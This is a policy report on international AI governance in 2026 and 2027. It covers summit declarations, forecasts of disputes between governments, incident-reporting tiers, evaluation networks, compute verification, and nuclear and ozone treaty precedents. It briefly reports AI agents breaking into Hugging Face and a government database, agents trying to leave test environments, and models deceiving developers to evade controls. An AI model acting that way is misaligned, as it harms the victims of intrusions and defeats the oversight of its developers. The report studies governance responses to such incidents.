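If the Swiss propose a text like the Paris statement, with passages on safety and global governance, the United States will probably refuse to sign again. Almost every government could sign a text like New Delhi's, but those that signed the Call for Control would find it hard to defend at home after the incidents of 2026. Switzerland will probably stay closer to the New Delhi text and add a cautious paragraph on incidents, since the United States and China have already agreed that they want a channel for those.

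Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the November meeting in Paris that Britain still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

The G20's main attraction is that it includes both countries that lead in frontier AI. It is also a difficult audience, because only eight of its 19 member countries appear on the published lists for the Call for Control or the Paris Call: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. The other eleven include the United States, China, India, Russia and Brazil. The four governments in the table that signed the Call for Control (Kenya, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan) are not members, though Britain could invite them as guests.

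An absent member cannot always block consensus. G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 even though the United States boycotted the summit. Britain could also try to get standards adopted without American support, but they would have little influence over most of the companies they were written for.

### Six likely disputes

All six subjects below will probably divide governments in 2027, though some of the arguments will take place only in private, during drafting. The percentages are rough judgements based on how governments have signed, voted and spoken since 2023.

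| Issue | Forecast for 2027 | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | The United States will not endorse a text that requires tests before release | 85% | An American signature on such a requirement |
| International institution | The United States and China will not both support formal negotiations on a body that can verify compliance | 90% | Both vote for, or endorse, a mandate to negotiate |
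| Assured access to models | No government of a major supplier will publicly promise notice before cutting off a frontier model | 75% | A published promise, even to a few allies |
| Open weights | The Geneva declaration will set no limit on publishing them | 90% | A capability threshold above which developers must withhold weights |
| Money for capacity-building | None of the three meetings will oblige governments to pay | 90% | Fixed contributions or a binding schedule of payments |
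| Military use | The UN Dialogue and the Geneva declaration will keep to civil uses | 85% | A commitment on military AI in either outcome |

### Testing and an international institution

Mandatory testing is the most likely subject of an open dispute, because governments including Norway, Finland, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore already asked for it in writing in September. Britain and France will probably support them but accept softer wording, as they did in the Paris Call. The United States will lead the opposition. India is likely to be closer to the American position, since the declaration it drafted in New Delhi favoured "industry-led voluntary measures".

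China does not fit on either side. It already makes companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch, so it has no objection in principle to checks before release, but it would object to foreign inspectors or to a rule letting Washington decide which Chinese models are safe. Signatures on the AI Opportunity Partnership are a poor guide to who would resist testing, because Estonia and Kazakhstan signed both that text and the Call for Control.

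The forecast gives a 15% chance that the United States will change its position, because the administration's policy on frontier models has been unstable. In June 2026 the policy went from a voluntary review to a compulsory cut-off in ten days. Another serious incident could change it just as suddenly, perhaps towards testing by American agencies.

Most of the same governments favour exploring an international institution, and France has proposed a global mechanism. The United States rejects the idea, and Russia wants each state to decide its own controls. Britain prefers to start with standards. China supports a central role for the UN, but it has just founded its own organisation and has not said it would accept verification.

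*Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026), a notice for a Carnegie Endowment event, identifies two obstacles to the UN's ambitions: rivalry between the United States and China, and "zero-sum competition" between the companies that hold most AI capabilities.

The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote without the United States. Such negotiations are more likely than the 10% forecast in the table, which covers only negotiations that both leading AI powers support. Without those two powers, negotiators could design an inspectorate, but it would have very few frontier developers to inspect.

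### Access to models and open weights

The argument over assured access will divide suppliers from customers, so the United States and China may be on the same side. Both want the freedom to decide what their companies send abroad. Their customers include members of both blocs, such as Singapore, India, Kenya and Kazakhstan, as well as most of Europe, and all would benefit from a promise of notice before access is cut off.

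This forecast is the least certain because the United States has a commercial reason to compromise. It might promise notice only to members of Pax Silica, which would prove the forecast wrong. That would also divide the customers, since Kenya and Brazil would see the United States give others a guarantee that it withheld from them.

Governments have so far avoided a dispute over open weights through careful wording. In the Paris statement they favoured "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", and in New Delhi they praised open-source applications "where appropriate". Governments can accept both phrases whether they want to restrict the strongest models or publish them.

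The dispute would begin if somebody proposed a capability limit. China would oppose it, as would many countries that rely on free models and probably France, whose leading AI company, Mistral AI, publishes some of its weights. Some of the governments most worried about misuse would support it. The United States could take either side, because its officials want American open models to succeed abroad but also accuse Chinese laboratories of building theirs on American ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models for commercial reasons, China would have much less to lose from a limit, and the sides could change quickly.

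### Money for capacity-building

Governments made capacity-building their first priority in the UN's consultation, and nobody will speak against it, but they will disagree about who pays and who controls the money. Kenya, South Africa, Pakistan and other importers of AI have the most to gain from a common fund. The United States is the least likely to contribute through the UN, and European governments will prefer voluntary pledges to fixed shares. China can support the importers in public while spending mainly through its own programmes, where it gets the credit and chooses the technology.

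Smaller coalitions are a more likely source of funds. At the Paris summit, Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia founded a Public Interest AI Platform to support shared data, computing power and training. The group includes both likely donors and likely recipients, so it could start without a global agreement between the two.

Companies may also contribute money. Tanner and colleagues describe the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU's secretary-general launched in July 2026 with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include other national leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, and its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. Voluntary contributions from such groups, even large ones, would not contradict the forecast.

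### Military use

Governments have kept military AI out of both the UN Dialogue and the summits, so the first disagreement would be about whether to discuss it at all.

António Guterres and many smaller states want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia want to keep their freedom of action. Tanner and colleagues report that on 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the Defense Department to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The memorandum also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Because the administration will not accept such limits from its own suppliers, it is also unlikely to accept them from a Swiss drafting committee.

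The civil limit is under some pressure, however. The Call for Control says AI must be "developed and used in line with international law" and does not exclude armed forces. Switzerland also has more reason than most hosts to raise military AI, because it is the depositary of the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. It could do so at a side event and leave the subject out of the declaration, which is probably the most the United States and Russia would tolerate.

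## What a consensus would require

A substantive agreement on AI would need a shared definition of a serious incident, evaluations that different countries can compare, and a way to check compliance without exposing secrets. It would also need assured access for countries that accept the rules, and money to help poorer countries follow them. Researchers and officials have worked on all five, but have made much more progress on some than on others.

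### What to report, and to whom

Incident reporting has the broadest support. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for it, and both of the autumn's joint texts call for it. But governments have not agreed on what to report. The signatories of the Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm.

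Existing laws define incidents differently. The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if it causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI system wrongly denied benefits to disabled people, that could therefore be a serious incident in the EU but not in California. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that breach might fall outside both definitions.

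A workable definition would cover harm above a set level, and also any case in which a system acted outside its developer's control on someone else's computers, whether or not it did damage. One possible scheme has three levels:

| Level | Example | Who must hear of it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails | The national testing institute, in confidence | 30 days |
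| Serious incident | An agent gets into another organisation's systems | The developer's government, the victim and the victim's government | 72 hours |
| Emergency | An attack is still spreading | All participating governments | 24 hours |

The third column matters most. Australia did not learn that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database until months later. If a developer has to tell its own government first and wait for permission to tell anyone else, a foreign victim is warned only if that government allows it. Under this scheme, the developer would warn the victim directly. Companies would have legal protection for reporting near misses, but not for reporting serious harm.

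### Evaluations that governments can compare

Suppose two institutes test whether the same model can break into computer networks. One allows a single attempt at each task and finds that the model succeeds 20% of the time. The other allows ten attempts, supplies better tools and gets 60%. Both results could be correct, but a minister who saw only one would misjudge how much experts agree.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

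*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight points on which the members agree. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. The members had not agreed on how much to publish about dangerous capabilities or how far to standardise reports. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they have since completed their first guide to best practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, recording settings and drawing out a model's full ability.

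The members have also run three joint tests. In the first, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they compared methods and ran the same model on two testing platforms. The second, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined safeguards in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards can work differently across languages, and the members now agree that evaluations should account for this. The third, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

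Evaluators often use one AI model to judge another's answers, because human judges are slow and expensive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that in the agent test, this automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan regulator therefore needs human reviewers more than a British one does, but usually has less money to pay them.

The same study found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Four institutes outside the leading group contributed substantially to the design. Kenya, which designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, was the only one of the four that did not run any models, so it depended on others to carry out the tests it helped design.

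The network is a good basis for an agreement, but it has gaps. China and India are not members. The United States is a member but is not listed as a participant in the second and third tests. The members have agreed on how to measure a danger, which is easier than agreeing on how much of it to accept.

To fill the first gap, the members could invite Chinese laboratories to a joint test of open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The weights are already public, so no company or government would have to reveal any. Governments could then agree to accept each other's results for the dangers that the methods prove reliable at testing, as long as institutes from at least two countries had run the test.

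### Verification that protects secrets

The amount of verification an agreement needs depends on what governments promise. If they promise only that every frontier model will be tested before release, a breach is fairly easy to spot, because companies release models in public. Inspectors mainly have to confirm that the model on sale is the one the institutes tested. A promise to limit training is much harder to check, because a government could break it in a secret facility.

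*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing work is what its owner says it is, and that there is no large undeclared work.

For declared work, *confidential computing* offers a partial solution. This feature of some AI chips lets agreed code run on private data and releases only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined in which each party kept its own data private. Testers need secrecy as much as developers do, because a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state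 secrets from American or Chinese intelligence agencies.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something stronger for a whole data centre:

1. Devices on every cable in or out compute a *hash* of the traffic, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
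3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

Random checks can catch an operator who falsifies only a small fraction of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is. The monitoring system is still only a design, however. It would stop an operator from secretly sending results out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop secret work inside the building or help with data centres that inspectors have not found.

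Hidden data centres are the weak point of any limit on training, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

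If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reference point in the South Korean and Chinese rules. A hidden site near the edge of what satellites can find could therefore just about break a treaty limit at that level. But one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which the 100 chips in the container could reach in the same ten months. Negotiators will also have to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, which will make it harder for inspectors to enforce.

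| Method | What it can check | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Declared data centres | Yes, but it needs many inspectors |
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how much computing power | Yes, if the companies cooperate |
| Satellite images | Large hidden sites | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |
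| Confidential computing | Claims about a finished commercial model | Yes, but not against a major intelligence agency |
| Hashing of data-centre traffic | Whether declared work accounts for the traffic | No, only a design |
| Proof of training | How a developer trained a model | No, it needs more research |
| Meters inside chips | How much computation took place | No, it needs years of development |

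Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Meters inside chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Ansari is more cautious than Harack about confidential computing, because current versions did not work across the many chips used in a large training run. The two views are compatible if inspectors use confidential computing to test finished models but do not rely on it to monitor training.

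*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments can often make up for immature verification technology by allowing more physical access. This is technically sound but politically difficult. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The verification methods that work today are mostly intrusive, and those that would best protect secrets are not ready.

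The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem over nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 their disagreement about a complete ban came down to the number of on-site inspections a year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept three. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. An AI agreement could likewise start with the testing of released models, which governments can already check.

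Even good equipment will produce false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a hash mismatch can result from cheating or from a random computer error. Excusing every mismatch would make cheating safe, while treating every one as a violation would soon cause the agreement to collapse. Governments would first have to run the system without penalties for a trial period to learn how often it goes wrong.

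### Access that a government can rely on

A supplier cannot promise uninterrupted access to a frontier model, because it may have to withdraw one that proves dangerous, but it can promise notice of a suspension, the reasons for it, a fallback and a review of the decision. A hospital abroad could then plan for a suspension as it does for a power cut.

In return, a customer country would have to protect any equipment or weights it received, check who was using them, act against misuse and report incidents. Verification could make suppliers more willing to accept this exchange. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could check how customers used advanced chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Verification could also benefit customers. Harack describes services that could prove to a foreign buyer that they keep none of its data.

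Countries that cannot pay would gain little from a right to buy. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. It calls for a UN framework for regional centres, shared computing power and data in many languages, with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits to help pay for it.

These forms of help carry different risks. Credits for a model that runs on the supplier's machines create little danger but leave the recipient dependent. Shared computing power gives the recipient more freedom, including the freedom to remove a model's safeguards. A sensible agreement would offer credits quickly and widely, and shared computing power to countries that have set up the necessary supervision.

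### The nuclear bargain

Politicians often compare AI with nuclear weapons. One candidate for UN Secretary-General did so in September 2026, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The most relevant part of nuclear diplomacy is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and tied restraint on nuclear weapons to access to peaceful nuclear technology.

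Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

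About 190 states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only four states outside it are known or believed to have nuclear weapons: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq joined but hid a weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites Iraq declared. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement, which is voluntary.

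The treaty's record on access is weaker. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund relies on voluntary contributions, with a target of about €90 million a year in the early 2020s. Supplier countries set up their own group to decide who could buy sensitive technology. In 2008 that group made an exception for India, which gained access to nuclear fuel and reactors without joining the treaty. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if suppliers gave privileged access to large or friendly countries that had not accepted the rules.

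The physical comparison between AI and nuclear material fails because inspectors can count nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing it requires large, unusual plants. A model's weights fit on a few disks, and anyone with access can copy them.

The bargain would also differ from the treaty's, in which the countries receiving technology gave something up. Most countries that import AI have no frontier model to give up, so the main restraint would fall on the suppliers, who would also be providing the access. Importers can offer markets, careful supervision and prompt incident reports, which the US government would value, but much less than a promise not to build a bomb.

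### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. Its parties agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year got ten extra years to comply. The parties also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers.

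China and India would not join the protocol without financial help. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the agreed extra costs of compliance. Rich countries contribute according to the UN's scale of dues, and the fund's committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally controlled.

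Three features would transfer well to AI: more time for poorer countries, fixed contributions, and an equal say over the money. Spread evenly over the 150 countries without a computing hub, $965 million would give each about $2 million a year, enough for a small team to evaluate models and handle incident reports, but not enough for data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend more than the fund's annual budget every five hours in 2026.

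The comparison with CFCs fails because AI often has no safer substitute. Companies replaced CFCs with other chemicals, so people could keep their refrigerators. With AI, the useful ability is often also the dangerous one, as with finding weaknesses in software.

Cheating on the CFC ban also left evidence in the air, which a secret AI training run would not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising although official production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

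### A clause that trades testing for access

An agreement could borrow the exchange from the nuclear treaty and the money from the ozone one. In outline, its central clause might read:

> 1. Each participant will require two recognised institutes from different countries to test any model above the agreed capability threshold before its developer releases it.
> 2. A participant that supervises use and reports incidents may buy access to a tested model on the same terms as domestic customers.
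> 3. A supplier's government may suspend access only because of a serious danger. It will give 14 days' notice or, in an emergency, explain its reasons within 72 hours. Hospitals and essential services may keep using an earlier model.
> 4. An expert panel will publish an opinion on any suspension within ten days.
> 5. Low-income participants will have five years to meet their duties, and a fund will pay the cost.

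| Participant | Gains | Loses | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More trust in its exports, and tests of Chinese models | Freedom to cut off customers without explanation | Foreigners would judge its security decisions |
| China | Recognition for its models, and some protection against sudden cut-offs | Freedom to publish weights without foreign tests | Outsiders might see its secrets, and the clause leaves out chips |
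| EU | Continuity of service, and influence over tests outside Europe | Some control over how it tests models under its own law | The clause ignores bias and other present harms |
| Sierra Leone | Access, money, and early warnings | Scarce officials' time | Richer countries would write the tests and still own the models |

If the clause had been in force, the Commerce Department could still have suspended Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, but it would have had to explain the danger by 15 June and say why nationality should decide who could use the model. Foreign hospitals could have kept using an earlier model. The panel would have given its opinion by 22 June, eight days before the restrictions ended. The United States could have ignored the opinion, but its allies would have known whether independent experts were convinced of the danger.

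American officials would probably dislike the third and fourth paragraphs most. Their reasons might rest on intelligence they could not show to a foreign panel. Negotiators could let the panel work from a summary, or let the supplier choose the panel's members from an agreed list, though either would make its opinion less independent. Compulsory tests would also require Washington to reverse its current policy.

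The second paragraph creates a deeper conflict. Read literally, it would let Chinese companies buy the best American models on the same terms as American companies, which Washington would refuse. If the text let suppliers exclude strategic rivals, China would have little reason to accept foreign tests, and would point out that a right to buy models does not include the chips needed to build them. Perhaps both countries could accept the first paragraph and each offer the rest to its own customers.

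Chinese open-weight models need different treatment because customers already have assured access to any model they have downloaded, and the tests have to come before publication. A developer that already plans to publish would lose little except time, unless its model failed the tests.

The EU's objection is easier to meet, because the clause would not stop it from regulating bias through its own laws. Sierra Leone's objection is partly about quality, so the fund would have to pay for people who can find AI systems' faults in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. Sierra Leone would still depend on foreign suppliers, but it would have some notice, some money and a published opinion to cite when something went wrong.

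### Three routes to an agreement

The most ambitious route is a single agreement open to every country. Camelli and de Mooij propose a UN roadmap with six annexes, including common frameworks for evaluating frontier models and for access to infrastructure, and templates for countries to recognise each other's rules. The great advantage of this route is that importers of AI would help write the agreement, and negotiators could trade concessions on safety for concessions on access. But the UN Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a text, and the United States rejects global governance of AI. A text that needed everyone's consent would probably be as weak as the New Delhi declaration.

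A coalition could move faster. If the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and others agreed to buy only frontier models that had passed common tests, companies that wanted their business would have a reason to cooperate. Other governments could join by accepting the same rules, much as trade restrictions drew countries into the Montreal Protocol. The coalition could pool its testing and share the results with poorer members. But it could not guarantee access to American models, because the US government would still control their export. A developer might also withhold its best model from the coalition's market, and members would then have to decide whether to relax their rules or go without the model.

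The remaining option is a set of separate, narrow agreements. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that only networked and distributed cooperation can respond to the pace of AI development. Each agreement could have its own members. China and the United States could both join one on incidents without ever agreeing on export controls, and a dispute over chips need not stop laboratories from comparing tests.

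The main objection to narrow agreements is that they break the link between safety and access. Rich countries could get their incident reports and tests quickly, while poorer ones waited for a funding agreement that never came. Negotiators can reduce this problem by including something for both sides in each agreement. An agreement on incident reporting, for example, could guarantee warnings to every member and fund the offices that receive them.

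Narrow agreements on incidents and evaluation are the best place to start, because they need the least trust and can include both leading AI powers. The exchange of testing for access suits a coalition better, because members must enforce rules in their own markets. A universal agreement is least likely in the next few years. The UN could still help by giving countries outside the coalition a say in the rules while those rules can still be changed.

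### Whether it will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better-designed summits or clearer principles can solve the problem. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements, China cannot accept the necessary verification, and middle powers worry about losing access. Rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. In a crisis, governments face shorter deadlines, find it harder to block an agreement, and are more likely to see cooperation as a solution.

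Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They do not want an AI crisis, and they accept that past crises have not reliably produced good governance, giving the disjointed response to COVID-19 as one example. They also note that crises tend to bring existing mechanisms into use rather than create new ones, so they want governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and set up back-channels between experts.

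Chernobyl supports the argument only in part. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the 1986 explosion, but they did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

The events of 2026 weaken the case further. AI agents broke into outside systems, and governments responded with two non-binding texts and a plan for a channel. Those incidents may have done too little damage to count as a crisis, but the cut-off of Fable 5 shows that a government may respond to alarm by acting quickly and alone, and shutting out its allies. After a worse incident, governments might blame each other, particularly if nobody could quickly establish whether a person or a runaway system was responsible. A complete loss of control might leave no opportunity to govern better afterwards.

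The ozone treaty also shows that governments can sometimes act on a warning. They agreed to it two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, before most people had suffered visible harm. But they had an unusually clear measurement and an industry that could switch to other products, and AI diplomacy so far has neither.

Preparation makes sense whether or not a crisis comes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws the same lesson from nuclear verification, arguing that the technical work should be done now even if a political opening seems unlikely. It also proposes an exchange between verification experts. Some of the groundwork already exists. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and American scholars, sets out ways to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors could check, and calls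 for research on methods that both countries would trust.
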